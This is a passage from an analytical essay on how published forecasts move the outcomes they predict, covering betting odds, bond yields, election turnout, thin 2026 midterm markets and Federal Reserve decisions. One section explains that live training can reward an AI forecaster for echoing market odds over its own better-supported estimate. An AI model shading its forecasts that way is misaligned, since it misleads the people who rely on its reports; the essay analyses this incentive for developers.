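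While the error lasted, the odds of a Republican victory on PredictIt, a betting site, rose above 50%. Yields on US government bonds also rose briefly, by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Yields rise when bond prices fall, and a rise of 0.03 points corresponds to a fall of about a quarter of one per cent in the price of a typical ten-year bond. Investors had a plausible reason to sell. Financial experts said that investors expected low taxes and high spending from a Republican House, and therefore more inflation, which makes a bond's fixed payments worth less.

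The experts also argued that the move in yields was unlikely to be noise, because little else was happening in the United States and the only market then trading was in Britain, where it was one in the morning. The error strengthens the case that the forecast caused the moves. The forecast jumped to 60% although the Republicans' real prospects had not improved nearly so much. A fault in a model can change the forecast without a matching change in the facts, as can the randomness that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found useful for isolating a forecast's effect.

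The weakness in this argument is that the faulty model used real early vote counts, which traders could also see, and they might have made the same mistake on their own. In that case, the counts moved both the forecast and the markets, and PredictIt's odds would have risen even if FiveThirtyEight had published nothing. The experts' point about the quiet hour rules out unrelated news but not the counts. The spike's brevity doesn't rule them out either, since later counts would have corrected the traders as well as the model.

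Minute-by-minute timing could help separate the two explanations. If PredictIt's odds jumped just after the forecast did, with no new vote counts in between, and fell as soon as FiveThirtyEight changed its model, the forecast was probably responsible. If the odds started to rise before the forecast did, the forecast probably didn't cause the rise.

An effect on PredictIt seems likely even without such a test, because people who bet on elections had good reason to watch a famous forecaster and few had a live model of their own. The case for an effect on bonds is weaker, because the move was small and bond traders had more resources for reading the results themselves. The forecast could still have reached the bond market indirectly, since some bond traders may have been watching PredictIt. Westwood and colleagues take the episode as evidence that forecasts were still influential after their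 apparent failure in 2016, but a single evening is only suggestive evidence of that.

If the forecast had any effect, it was on prices. At 8:30 pm it could barely have influenced which party would win the House, but it may have strongly influenced the answers to questions about PredictIt's odds or bond yields then.

### How a small price move changes a threshold question

Many forecasting questions are about whether a price will be above a certain level on a certain date. A price move too small to matter to most investors can substantially change the probability of that outcome.

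Suppose a price has no trend and its daily changes are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ (the daily volatility). Over T days, the standard deviation of the total change is σ√T. Now suppose that publishing a forecast shifts the price by δ, and that the shift lasts until the question resolves. The probability of finishing above the threshold then changes by approximately

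φ(d) × δ/(σ√T)

Here d is the distance from the current price to the threshold, measured in standard deviations of the total change. The normal density φ(d) is the height of the bell curve at that distance. It is about 0.40 when the price is at the threshold, 0.24 one standard deviation away and 0.05 two standard deviations away.

For a $100 share with a daily volatility of 2%, σ√T is about 4.5% over five days. A lasting rise of 1% adds 0.40 × 1/4.5, or about nine percentage points, to the probability that the share will cost more than $100 at the end of that period. Over 60 days, σ√T is 15.5% and the same rise adds only 2.6 points, because other events have much more time to outweigh it.

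The formula becomes inaccurate when the shift is large compared with σ√T, so the table gives the exact changes under the same assumptions. Each entry shows how many percentage points a lasting 1% rise adds to the probability of finishing above the threshold.

| Threshold | 1 day left | 5 days left | 60 days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the current price | 19.1 | 8.8 | 2.6 |
| 5% above the current price | 1.7 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
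| 10% above the current price | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

A question with one day left can be the most or the least exposed, depending on how close the price is to the threshold. Real prices jump more often than a normal distribution implies, so the smallest entries are probably too low.

The shift must also last. Suppose a recommendation like Cramer's comes without other news, for a share with a daily volatility of 3%. If the price is 3.8% higher after one day than it would otherwise have been, the chance that it exceeds its level before the show rises from 50% to about 90%. After 50 days, when the price is still 1.1% higher than it would otherwise have been, the chance is only about two percentage points higher.

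Some questions resolve yes if a price reaches a given level at any time before a deadline. In the simple model above, a price that has reached the level is equally likely to finish above or below it, so the chance of reaching it is twice the chance of finishing above it. A lasting shift in the price therefore changes the probability about twice as much as it would for a question about the final price. A brief spike can also change the answer. If readers push the price over the level for ten minutes, the question resolves yes even if the price soon falls back.

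### Large markets and small ones

The same amount of money can have very different effects in different markets. Suppose the readers of a forecast buy US$2 million of euros. Traders exchange trillions of dollars in currency every day, so the purchase might raise the euro by 0.001%. With daily volatility of 0.5%, even a lasting rise of that size would add only about 0.04 percentage points to the chance that the euro is above its current price in five days.

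Suppose the readers instead spend the same US$2 million on an obscure crypto token that normally has US$500,000 of trades a day, and raise its price by 20%. Even with daily volatility of 8%, a lasting rise of 20% would add about 37 points to the same probability. These figures are invented, but the thousandfold difference is plausible. The effect depends on the size of the price shift relative to the market's usual movements. The token's price could easily move by 20% in five days anyway, which reduces its exposure somewhat.

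A forecast can still move a large market if it contains important information. If a trusted forecaster discovered that a central bank was about to devalue its currency, the first reader's trades might be small, but other traders would change their prices as soon as they learned the reason for those trades. The US$2 million trade in euros has so little effect because it gives other traders no new information.

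Mendler-Dünner and colleagues list house price predictions on the property website Zillow among the forecasts that directly affect the prices they predict. Each house has one seller and a few serious buyers, many of whom can look up the estimate before they negotiate. If the estimate is too high, no short seller can push the price back down. A published estimate may therefore affect the price of one house much more than the national average, unless the same website publishes estimates for most houses in the country.

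For goods that people produce, a forecast's effect on the price can reverse over time. A forecast of expensive wheat may persuade traders to buy and store wheat, which raises today's price. It may also persuade farmers to plant more, which lowers the price at harvest, as in the potato market described earlier. The forecast would then be self-fulfilling for a question about next week's price and self-defeating for one about next year's.

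### Betting odds as a training target

A developer who trains a forecaster can remove much of the noise from its reward by scoring it against betting odds instead of outcomes. If an event has a 60% chance and the forecaster says 60%, its Brier score will be 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. If the target is tomorrow's price of a contract that costs 60 cents today, the price will probably be within a few cents of 60. A new price is also available every day, while an event may take years to happen.

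But a model trained on market odds learns to forecast a price, and a published forecast may influence the price far more than the event. In the earlier example of a trader betting on the Colombian election, a forecast ten points above the market moved the odds by five points, a slope of 0.5. The invented slope for the winner of a large election was 0.001. Training on the odds instead of the winner would make the slope 500 times as large, and it might be larger still in a thin election market.

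A model that trains on old prices can't influence them, but it may learn to copy the current odds. If the model can read those odds, or articles that quote them, copying them is an easy way to get close to tomorrow's odds. A model that has learned to do this may be of little use on questions that nobody is betting on.

Live training can reward a forecaster for copying the market's odds even when it has good evidence that they are wrong. Suppose the market's odds are 30%, the forecaster has good evidence for 40%, and the odds move halfway towards whatever it publishes. If it publishes 40%, the odds rise to 35% and its error is five points. If it publishes 30%, the odds don't move and its error is zero. The reward favours the honest forecast only if traders find the same evidence before the developer checks the price.

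Developers and benchmark designers face a similar choice when a question won't resolve for years, such as whether people will land on Mars by 2040. Scoring a forecast against the latest market odds gives a quick provisional result, but until the question resolves, the forecaster is in effect predicting the odds. Readers of the forecast can easily move those odds if hardly anyone trades the contract, even though they can do almost nothing this week to affect a Mars landing.

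The circularity will get worse if AI systems set the odds. Preseen's Veselovsky expects them to dominate the betting sites soon, according to The Straits Times. A model trained on those odds would be learning largely from other models, some of which may have used its forecasts as input. A developer can avoid the problem by waiting for the event and training on the outcome. For questions that take too long to resolve, the odds are a safer target if the developer keeps the forecast private until it has recorded them.

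## Elections

A forecast can move the betting odds on an election within minutes, but it affects the result only if it changes who votes, whom they vote for, or what donors, journalists and candidates do during the campaign. Political scientists studied these effects with opinion polls for decades before websites began to publish win probabilities. They have found effects on turnout in some settings and none in others, and nobody appears to have shown that a published probability changed who won.

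### Bandwagons, underdogs and turnout

The bandwagon effect is a shift of votes towards the candidate who seems to be winning. It widens the leader's margin, so a forecast that causes it is self-fulfilling. The underdog effect is a shift towards the candidate who seems to be losing, which narrows the margin and makes the forecast self-defeating. Simon's proof that an election forecast can come true after publication allows for either effect. Both can happen in the same election, so a small net change may hide larger shifts in each direction.

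The turnout effect concerns whether people vote at all. In a formula that William Riker and Peter Ordeshook published in 1968, a person votes if

P × B + D > C

Whether someone votes can depend on the chance that their vote decides the election, the benefit if their preferred candidate wins, the satisfaction of doing their civic duty, and the inconvenience of voting, such as an hour in a queue. A forecast that the race is nearly settled lowers the chance that one vote decides it. That chance is already tiny in a national election, but the statistician Andrew Gelman has argued that the forecast is still relevant because many people vote for the good of the whole country. If the population doubles, the chance of casting the deciding vote roughly halves, but the total benefit doubles, so how close the race is still matters.

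The turnout effect can favour either candidate. If a forecast of 90% keeps equal numbers of each candidate's supporters at home, a tied race stays tied. The forecast is self-defeating if more of the favourite's supporters stay home out of complacency, and self-fulfilling if more of the opponent's supporters give up.

### How people respond to a win probability

Suppose the polls suggest that a candidate will get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two points. If the error is normally distributed, she has an 84% chance of winning. The 84% sounds much more decisive than the 52%, even though both describe the same race.

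Westwood and colleagues, who documented the FiveThirtyEight error of 2018, tested how people react to a candidate's expected vote share and chance of winning. They asked 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center panel to read about an imaginary Senate race in which candidate A shared most of the reader's views. Each person saw A's expected vote share, A's chance of winning, or both. The researchers randomly varied the vote share between 45% and 55% and calculated the matching chances of winning, which ranged from 13% to 87%.

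People who read that candidate A would get 55% of the vote expected A to get 56.5% on average, while those who read that A had an 87% chance of winning expected A to get 64.6%, a landslide. Some had mistaken the probability for the vote share, and about 9% of those who saw only a probability gave almost the same figure as their estimate of the vote share.

Readers who saw that A had an 87% chance of winning put the chance at 69.9% on average, so critics could say that they were underconfident about the winner. They also expected A to win by too much. Whether such a person is less likely to vote depends on which of these beliefs matters more. The survey could not settle that, because around 93% of people said they would vote whichever numbers they saw.

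The researchers therefore ran an online voting game with 1,171 players. Each player began with $15 and joined one of two teams in each of five rounds. A vote cost $1 and supposedly raised the team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw each team's projected vote share and probability of winning, both of which the researchers had chosen at random.

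Players voted less often when the probability was further from 50%. A 20-point advantage lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 1.8 to 5.1), and a 40-point advantage lowered it by 6.9 points. The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

A player whose sole aim was money should have voted only if the vote had more than a one in four chance of deciding the round. Players clearly didn't work this out. In a follow-up, the researchers told players that between about 32 and 512 people were playing, and the size of the group made no difference. People seem to go by a rough sense of whether their vote might matter, which makes it more plausible that the effect carries over to large elections.

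The game is still very different from a real vote. Players had no party or candidate, had heard nothing about the contest beforehand, and saw the forecast just before they decided. Real voters may have decided months earlier, and friends and campaigners will remind them to vote. Westwood and colleagues acknowledge that field experiments would be more realistic and that a candidate's keenest supporters may vote regardless of the forecast.

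There was also no sign in the game that players on the leading team reacted differently from players on the trailing one. That result alone suggests that forecasts would lower turnout on both sides rather than change the winner. Westwood and colleagues suspect that forecasts hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 because more of her supporters saw them. The websites that published win probabilities had left-leaning audiences, and over 30% of Democrats in a national survey expected her to win comfortably. People who expect a comfortable win are about 2.5% less likely to vote, but this correlation may not be causal.

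### Exit polls, early results and postcards

The largest effect on real turnout comes from France. Westwood and colleagues report that Morton and colleagues (2015) used a voting reform as a natural experiment and found that turnout was 12 percentage points lower in French overseas territories that voted after the release of exit polls. In the United States, television networks have sometimes announced the winner of a presidential election while people on the West Coast were still voting. Most studies of these early calls find small reductions in turnout.

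An exit poll is much stronger evidence than a forecast because it is based on votes already cast and arrives when the result is nearly settled. If near-certainty about the result lowers turnout by 12 points, a website's estimate a month earlier that a candidate has a 75% chance of winning should lower it by much less.

Experiments with weaker messages have had mixed results. Gerber and colleagues (2017) sent people postcards about how close an election was and found no effect on turnout. Nobody knows how many recipients read the postcards, so they may have failed because too few people saw the message. Another team telephoned people about polls showing a closer race and found higher turnout among those it reached. For most of the electorate, a forecast on a website is probably more like the postcard than the phone call.

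Gelman agreed that win probabilities mislead people but doubted that they have a large effect on turnout. Many things influence whether somebody votes, and he is generally sceptical of claims that a small intervention changes behaviour a lot. He also recalled that in 1980 people blamed the networks' early call for Ronald Reagan for the Democrats' poor results on the West Coast. Democrats had supposedly stayed at home that year because they expected to lose, and in 2016 because they expected to win. He suspected that the analysts, most of them Democrats, were treating Republicans' behaviour as fixed.

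This objection is stronger against the claim that forecasts helped Donald Trump than against the turnout effect, since players on both sides of the game voted less. Other critics pointed to surveys in which the format of a forecast did not significantly affect whether people said they would vote. Solomon Messing, one of the game's designers, replied that people can say they will vote without giving anything up, and that an effect is almost impossible to detect when 93% of them do. Gelman concluded that he did not know whether forecasts could swing an election.

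### When a turnout effect could change the winner

Oleg Urminsky, who has run similar experiments, pointed out a trade-off that limits the effect. If a race is very close, an accurate forecast is near 50% and gives people little reason to stay at home. A forecast of a lopsided race may discourage more people, but a huge number would have to stay at home to change the winner. The effect matters most when the forecast is confident but the race is close. That happened in 2016, when forecasters gave Clinton a 70 to 99% chance and she lost Michigan by 0.2 percentage points and Wisconsin by 0.8.

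Suppose candidates A and B are tied, and a website could publish either a 50% or a 70% chance that A wins. The forecast reaches 30% of A's supporters and 20% of B's. Of the readers who would vote after seeing 50%, 4% stay home if they see 70% instead, which is close to the effect in the game. A loses 1.2% of her votes and B loses 0.8% of his, so the margin moves against A by 0.2 percentage points. If the final margin has a standard deviation of three points, her chance of winning falls from 50% to 47.3%.

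The table applies the same 0.2-point shift to races where A is ahead. The influence slope assumes, as in the example, that the website chooses between two forecasts 20 points apart.

| A's expected lead | A's chance before the shift | Fall in A's chance | Influence slope α |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.7 points | −0.13 |
| 3 points | 84% | 1.7 points | −0.08 |
| 6 points | 98% | 0.4 points | −0.02 |
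| 10 points | 99.96% | 0.01 points | −0.0006 |

The slope for the tied race is more than a hundred times as large as the 0.001 guessed earlier for a large election, and it has the opposite sign. It is this large because the example assumes that real voters respond as strongly as players in the game. If they respond a twentieth as strongly, the slope is about −0.007, and a bandwagon effect of similar size would cancel it. Even the sign of α is therefore uncertain for most general elections.

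Few general elections are close enough for such a shift to matter much. The election encyclopedia Ballotpedia looked at Polymarket's odds for about 500 congressional and gubernatorial races on 27 July 2026. Only 70 of them had a favourite with a 51% to 80% chance of winning. In a seat that is safe for one party, that party's primary usually decides who wins.

### Primaries with several similar candidates

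A published forecast would probably change more votes in a primary than in a general election between two parties. A Democrat who reads that the Republican will probably win is unlikely to become a Republican. In a primary, the candidates usually belong to the same party and several may have nearly the same views, so a voter who likes two of them about equally loses almost nothing by switching to the one with the better chance. Gelman likewise expects polls to affect voters in many ways in such primaries, and much less in general elections.

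Suppose a moderate has 40% of the vote and two similar progressives have 30% each. If a forecast gives one progressive a much better chance than the other, and 40% of the other's supporters switch to her, she beats the moderate by 42% to 40%. Had the forecast favoured the other progressive, he might have won instead. As with the bank run described earlier, more than one forecast could come true.

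Candidates whom prediction markets had favoured also lost primaries in 2025 and 2026. Traders gave Francesca Hong a 95% chance in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, according to The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test*. She lost to David Crowley, who had trailed badly in the polls. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*, described the result as a blow to the markets' reputation. In New York's 2025 mayoral primary, traders favoured Andrew Cuomo for months and switched to the eventual winner, Zohran Mamdani, only after a prominent poll in the last days put him ahead, according to Axios' *Hot off accurate Mamdani, Trump calls, prediction markets show surprising muscle* (2025).

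Hong lost despite odds of 95%, so those odds probably didn't create a very strong bandwagon effect. They may still have created a modest one, because she might have lost by more if the odds had been lower. Odds also often follow the polls, as the New York case illustrates, so a candidate who rises in both may have gained nothing from the odds.

### Donors, journalists and candidates

A forecast may influence an election more through a few hundred donors, editors and campaign managers than through voters. These people have more power over the result than an ordinary voter, and more reason to read forecasts. Westwood and colleagues cite research showing that coverage of who was ahead affected donations, and that candidates' beliefs about how close a race was affected how they campaigned.

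Donors' responses to a forecast can also either help or hurt a candidate who is behind. A party's donors may move money from a general election that looks safe to one that looks close, which helps candidates who are slightly behind. In a primary, they may stop giving to anyone who seems to have no chance. A candidate whose forecast chance of winning falls from 15% to 5% could then lose the money she needed to recover, even if no voter saw the forecast.

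Forecasts can also affect an election by influencing officials outside the campaign. James Comey, the director of the FBI in 2016, said he felt obliged to tell Congress that he was reopening the investigation into Clinton's emails because he was certain she would win. The Obama administration's confidence in her victory reportedly contributed to its muted response to Russian interference. Either decision could have affected far more votes than one discouraged supporter's decision to stay home. But forecasts were only one of many reasons to expect Clinton to win, so neither case isolates their effect.

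News coverage shows market forecasts to people who have never visited a betting site. The Daily Upside reported that CBS, CNBC, CNN, Fox and the publisher of the Wall Street Journal all have partnerships with Kalshi or Polymarket. CNN's commentators use Kalshi's data in a segment called "The Odds", according to Fortune (2026). Davina Hurt, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *People are betting on elections in prediction markets. Congress is watching* (2026) that markets become part of an election if they begin to influence donors, the media and volunteers. She raised this as a possibility, and the article reports no measurement of it.

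Odds can also affect what people believe about a result, even when they don't affect the result itself. Traders gave the Republican Spencer Pratt a nearly 80% chance of reaching the run-off for mayor of Los Angeles in 2026. When he fell behind in the count, some people who had followed or bet on the race claimed fraud. The prediction market Kalshi told influencers who had repeated such claims to delete their posts.

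### Thin markets in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first since betting on elections became mainstream. Pew Research Center (2026) counted around 34,000 markets related to that year's elections on Kalshi and Polymarket, compared with about 2,300 in 2024. The 2026 markets attracted $2.7 billion in trading, but 90% of it went to about 3% of them. Nearly half of the markets had less than $1,000 in trades, up from 4% in 2024.

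A small bet can move the odds substantially in many prediction markets on congressional races. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), which covers these races up to 10 August, found that 87% of Polymarket's markets had less than $10,000 in trades. In 69% of those with current offers to buy and sell, a $100 bet would have moved the price by at least five cents. The top 1% of accounts made 68% of the trades by value, and trading may be more concentrated than that because one person can hold several accounts.

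One person who trusts an AI forecast could therefore reset the odds in many of these races. If a local reporter then quoted the new odds, they would look to readers like the opinion of a crowd. The group warns that small bets could influence news coverage, fundraising and perhaps voters in this way, but its data cover only bets and prices.

The bets have also become less focused on who will win. In 2024, 92% of the congressional markets that the group examined were about the winner of a race. By August 2026 only 55% were, and many of the others were about turnout, the margin of victory, endorsements or who would stand. A forecast can change some of these outcomes without affecting who wins, such as an endorsement that may depend on one person's decision.

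### The fake poll of August 2026

In August 2026 a 21-year-old man invented a polling company called Median Strategies and released false polls on races in Los Angeles, Wisconsin and Nevada. Several news organisations reported the figures as real. Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, promoted the poll that showed her doing well. According to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, the man called it a social experiment and denied betting on the races. People familiar with checks by the prediction market Kalshi said the company had found no bets by him on the races.

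The fake polls contained no information about the candidates, so any response to them was caused by the published numbers. FiveThirtyEight's faulty forecast, by contrast, used real vote counts.

Journalists and a candidate responded to the fake polls, but Kalshi's spokesman said the odds had barely moved because traders lose money if they act on bad information. The company also says a trader who put over a million dollars on Pratt in the Los Angeles primary moved the odds for only nine seconds. Both claims come from a company that wants people to trust its prices, and neither is much evidence about markets with less than $1,000 in trades. The fake polls could also have affected donors or voters who read the news stories, even if no price moved. Michigan Public reported no measurement of either effect.

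### Wrong odds and changed votes

The Campaign for Accountability, an advocacy group in Washington, studied Kalshi's odds on the day before 645 primary contests. HR NEWS (2026) reports that underdogs in the races the group classed as competitive won roughly 30% more often than the odds implied. For example, underdogs with an average implied chance of 20% would have won about 26% of the time. In one upset, Angie Nixon won Florida's Democratic Senate primary by more than ten points after Kalshi had put her chance at 5%.

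The Lever, a news outlet, relied on the study when it argued that betting odds shape how voters, donors and journalists judge who is electable. The result doesn't show this. If the odds had created a bandwagon that traders failed to foresee, favourites would have won more often than the odds implied. The result would fit better with an underdog effect, complacency among the favourites' supporters, or traders who were overconfident about the favourites and influenced nobody.

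The pattern may not hold generally either. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined over 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found the opposite, that longshots won less often than their prices implied. Competitive primaries may be an exception, or the advocacy group's result may depend on which races it counted as competitive.

Errors in the odds could nevertheless help researchers test whether the odds affect votes. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* describes a study of more than 2,500 markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign, in which Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang found identical contracts trading at different prices on different exchanges. The candidates' actual chances did not depend on the exchange, so the price gaps changed only the odds that people saw. If one news channel quotes Kalshi and another quotes Polymarket, researchers could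 check whether donations or turnout among their viewers diverge when the two prices diverge. They would need to compare changes over time, because the two audiences would differ anyway.

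## Central banks and governments that act on market expectations

The officials who set interest rates watch market prices closely and may prefer not to surprise traders. A forecast that moves those prices can therefore influence their decision even if none of the officials has read it. Officials may also act to prevent the outcome that traders expect, as when a falling share price prompts a regulator to rescue a bank.

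### Reading an expected interest rate from a price

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, sets its main interest rate at eight scheduled meetings a year. Traders bet on the rate with futures contracts that settle at 100 minus the average rate over a particular month. Subtracting today's price from 100 therefore gives the market-implied expectation, which is the average rate for that month at which the contract would be fairly priced.

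Suppose the rate is 4.33% in August and the October contract trades at 95.86. The implied rate for October is 100 − 95.86 = 4.14%, which is 0.19 percentage points lower. If the Fed will either hold the rate in September or cut it by 0.25 points, the implied chance of a cut is 0.19/0.25, or about 76%.

Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) used this method in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* to derive a 75% chance of a quarter-point cut in September 2025 from the October contract. They argue that the assumption of only two outcomes is often wrong. In the invented example, the same price would also fit a 38% chance of a half-point cut and a 62% chance of no change.

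Kalshi's contracts avoid this problem because each one pays a dollar if the rate ends up above a stated level. On 22 July 2025, a contract on the rate being above 4% after the December meeting cost 40 cents, and one on its being above 4.25% cost 22 cents. The difference implies an 18% chance that the top of the Fed's target range would be 4.25%. Neither kind of price is a pure forecast, because a firm that would lose money if rates stayed high may knowingly overpay for a contract that pays out if they do.

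### How expectations can influence the Fed

Suppose futures prices imply a 60% chance that the Fed will cut interest rates, and a well-known AI system publishes a forecast of 40%. Funds that trust the forecast trade on the difference, and the implied chance falls to 50%. The Fed's rate-setting committee then sees that a cut would surprise more people than it would have the day before.

Fed officials have long worried about surprising investors. *The Fed, the Bond Market, and Gradualism in Monetary Policy* (Stein and Sunderam, 2018) quotes Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, at a meeting in March 1994. He thought the Fed's interest rate would eventually have to reach 4 to 4.5%, but he preferred a quarter-point rise because he feared that half a point would cause too much instability. In 2004 he hoped that markets would respond to each rise "with a shrug". Stein and Sunderam also counted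 terms such as "bond market" and "volatility" in 216 transcripts of the Fed's rate-setting committee from 1985 to 2011, and found that their frequency rose about fourfold. They acknowledge that this measure is crude, since officials can discuss markets without deferring to them.

In Stein and Sunderam's model, the Fed knows something about its own intentions that traders don't. If it decides that the rate should be a full point higher, it may start with a rise of only a quarter of a point so that long-term rates don't jump. But traders learn that a small rise means more to come, so they react strongly to it, which makes the Fed even more reluctant to move. Stein and Sunderam conclude that a central bank less worried about bond prices would serve the public better.

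A central bank's reluctance to surprise markets can also make an arbitrary belief partly come true. Stein and Sunderam imagine that the Fed is deciding whether to start reducing its bond purchases. Traders have somehow come to believe that it will do so only if the next jobs report shows more than 200,000 new jobs. The report shows 160,000, a difference the Fed considers meaningless. But reducing purchases would now surprise traders and make bond yields jump, so the Fed may wait.

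In an invented example, suppose the Fed's private view of the case for tapering is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and it would taper if that number were above zero. If traders expect this, either decision changes their estimate of the Fed's view by 0.5, so wanting to avoid surprises gives the Fed no reason to prefer one. Now suppose that after the jobs report, traders think the Fed will taper only if its view is above 0.5, which has a 25% chance. Tapering would then change their estimate by 0.75, and waiting by only 0.25. If the larger surprise from tapering leads the Fed to taper only when its view is above 0.3, the true chance of a taper is 35%. Starting from 50%, the market's odds have fallen by 25 points and the true chance by 15, a slope of 0.6.

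An AI forecast could have the same effect as the jobs report. If each ten-point change in the forecast moved the market's odds by one point, the influence slope α would be 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. This slope is far above the 0.001 guessed earlier for a large election and about half the figure for the executive with a product to launch.

The Fed may have a second reason to defer to traders. In the model in *Monetary Policy with Opinionated Markets* (Caballero and Simsek, 2022), traders who think the Fed is about to make a mistake change today's demand for goods and services. The Fed then partly accommodates their view even though it disagrees.

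### A central bank that follows forecasts too closely

A central bank could base its decisions entirely on private forecasts, such as inflation forecasts from professionals or asset prices. In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) found that using such forecasts to target inflation strictly is typically inconsistent with any equilibrium in which people form their expectations rationally.

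In a simplified version of the problem, a central bank wants inflation to be 2%, and forecasters know about a shock that the bank can't see. The shock would push inflation to 3% if the bank did nothing, and a one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by one point. If the bank always offset such shocks, forecasters would always predict 2%. But then the bank would see the same forecast whether the shock was large, small or absent, so it wouldn't know what rate to set. Inflation would miss the target, and the 2% forecast would be wrong.

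The bank could respond less than fully. Suppose it raises the rate by k points for each point by which the forecast exceeds 2%. The forecast that comes true is then 2 + 1/(1 + k) percent. If k is 1, the forecast and inflation are both 2.5%. If k is 9, they are both 2.1%, which is much closer to the target, but most of the forecasters' warning has disappeared. The bank must also react strongly to tiny differences, so an error of 0.1 points in reading the forecasts would move the interest rate by 0.9 points. Bernanke and Woodford similarly warn that policies close to strict targeting are likely to have undesirable properties.

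Bernanke and Woodford also found that rules based on forecasts can easily allow several outcomes. At the extreme, if a central bank always set whatever interest rate traders expected, an expectation of 3% would produce a rate of 3%, and 5% would produce 5%. Every forecast would be a fixed point, and a forecaster whom all traders believed would in effect set the rate. Bernanke and Woodford conclude that private forecasts may contain useful information but that a central bank ultimately needs its own model of the economy.

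*Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices* (Morris and Shin, 2018) studies a milder form of the same circularity. The economist Paul Samuelson compared a central bank that watches markets to a monkey that doesn't realise it is reacting to its own reflection. In Morris and Shin's model, traders want to match the bank's decision. Each has some private information about the economy, and all have heard the same conventional wisdom.

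In their numerical example, the private information is twice as precise as the conventional wisdom. If the bank ignores the market, traders give their private information two-thirds of the weight. If the bank gives the market 63% of the weight in its decision, that share falls to 42%. If the bank relied on the market alone, traders would ignore their private information, and prices would contain only the conventional wisdom. A weight of 63% is the best choice for a bank that can commit to a rule in advance. A bank that can't commit gives the market a weight of 71%, which makes the price less informative.

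A widely read AI forecast could become the conventional wisdom in this model. The committee might then treat a price as the combined judgement of thousands of traders when it mostly reflected one forecast. A more accurate public forecast wouldn't necessarily help the bank, because traders would rely on it more and their trades would reveal less of their own information.

Market prices can also reflect a central bank's own guidance. The price of inflation swaps, contracts that protect pension funds and others against inflation, began to move very closely with bond yields, especially after 2014. Morris and Shin suggest that central banks' guidance may be part of the reason. If a bank has signaled that it watches swap prices, traders will expect easier policy when those prices fall, and will buy bonds. Bond yields may then fall before the bank acts.

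### When a low price brings a rescue

Officials can also act to prevent an outcome because traders fear it. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) studies decisions such as whether a board should replace a chief executive or a regulator should intervene in a bank. When traders expect a rescue, the price of the firm's securities rises, which makes it harder to tell from the price whether a rescue is necessary.

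Suppose a bank is either sound or weak, and most banks are sound. A sound bank's shares are worth $100. A weak bank's shares are worth $60 without a rescue and $100 with one. The regulator wants to rescue only weak banks but, unlike traders, it doesn't know which kind this bank is.

| What the regulator does if the bank is weak | Share price if sound | Share price if weak | Why this can't last |
|---|---|---|---|
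| Rescues it | $100 | $100 | The regulator can't tell the banks apart, and most need no help |
| Does nothing | $100 | $60 | The low price reveals the weak bank, so the regulator wants to rescue it |

This example has no equilibrium. The two prices match exactly only because of the numbers chosen, but real banks vary in how weak they are, so a rescued bank will often be worth about as much as a somewhat healthier one that needs no help.

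Bond and colleagues find that a regulator can solve the problem if it has fairly precise information of its own, for instance from inspectors, because it can then learn the rest from the price. With moderately precise information, it may misread the price and intervene too much or too little, and with poor information it can't learn from the price at all. They suggest adding a prediction market on whether the bank will be rescued. Suppose the bank's shares cost $100 and a contract pays a dollar if there is a rescue. The bank is probably weak if the contract costs 95 cents and probably sound if it costs five cents.

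A published forecast of a bank's failure may therefore be self-defeating. Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing if the forecast stays private, but publishing a forecast of 60% prompts a rescue that cuts the chance to 10%. The exposure is then −20 percentage points. But the same forecast could instead cause a run, as in the earlier newspaper example, and make failure more likely. The sign of the exposure depends largely on whether the regulator acts before the depositors do. In either case, a question about whether the regulator will intervene would probably resolve yes more often.

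### Do committees follow markets or do markets predict committees?

Diercks and colleagues report that at every Fed meeting since 2022, the committee chose the outcome that Kalshi's traders had considered most likely the day before. This could be because the committee avoided surprising markets, or because traders were good at predicting a committee that ignored them.

Traders base their predictions partly on what officials say and on economic data that officials can also see. The implied chance of a rate cut in July 2025 rose to 25% after remarks by two Fed governors, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, and fell after an unexpectedly strong jobs report. By the eve of a meeting, the Fed has had weeks to prepare traders for its decision. Kalshi differed from the futures market on one meeting, in September 2024, when traders were divided between a quarter-point and a half-point cut. They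 leaned towards half a point, and the committee chose it, but one close call is little evidence of whether the Fed followed traders or traders anticipated the Fed.

Bond and Goldstein observe in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* that government actions often follow movements in financial markets, but this could happen because markets influence the actions or because they predict them. Greenspan's remarks are better evidence of influence because he was explaining to colleagues why he preferred a smaller rise, and the transcripts would not be public for years. They still don't show that a particular shift in the market's odds changed a decision. Axios' *Why the Fed might want to jolt the markets* (2022) reported that the Fed likes to move gradually but might act more abruptly if its leaders decided that they were too far behind. Markets probably influence the timing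 and size of some rate changes, but most of the agreement between prices and decisions comes from good prediction.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need changes in the market's odds that were unrelated to the economy or the committee's intentions. One source could be a jobs report like the one Stein and Sunderam imagine. If traders were fixated on 200,000 jobs, reports of 195,000 and 205,000 would produce different odds despite describing nearly the same economy. If the Fed's decisions also differed, the odds would probably be the reason. A faulty forecast that moved the odds could serve the same purpose, as long as officials didn't believe it. Researchers could check the meeting transcripts, which the Fed releases after about five years, to see whether officials mentioned the odds or changed their minds. Collecting enough cases could take decades, because the Fed has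 only eight scheduled meetings a year.

### Official use of prediction markets and AI forecasts

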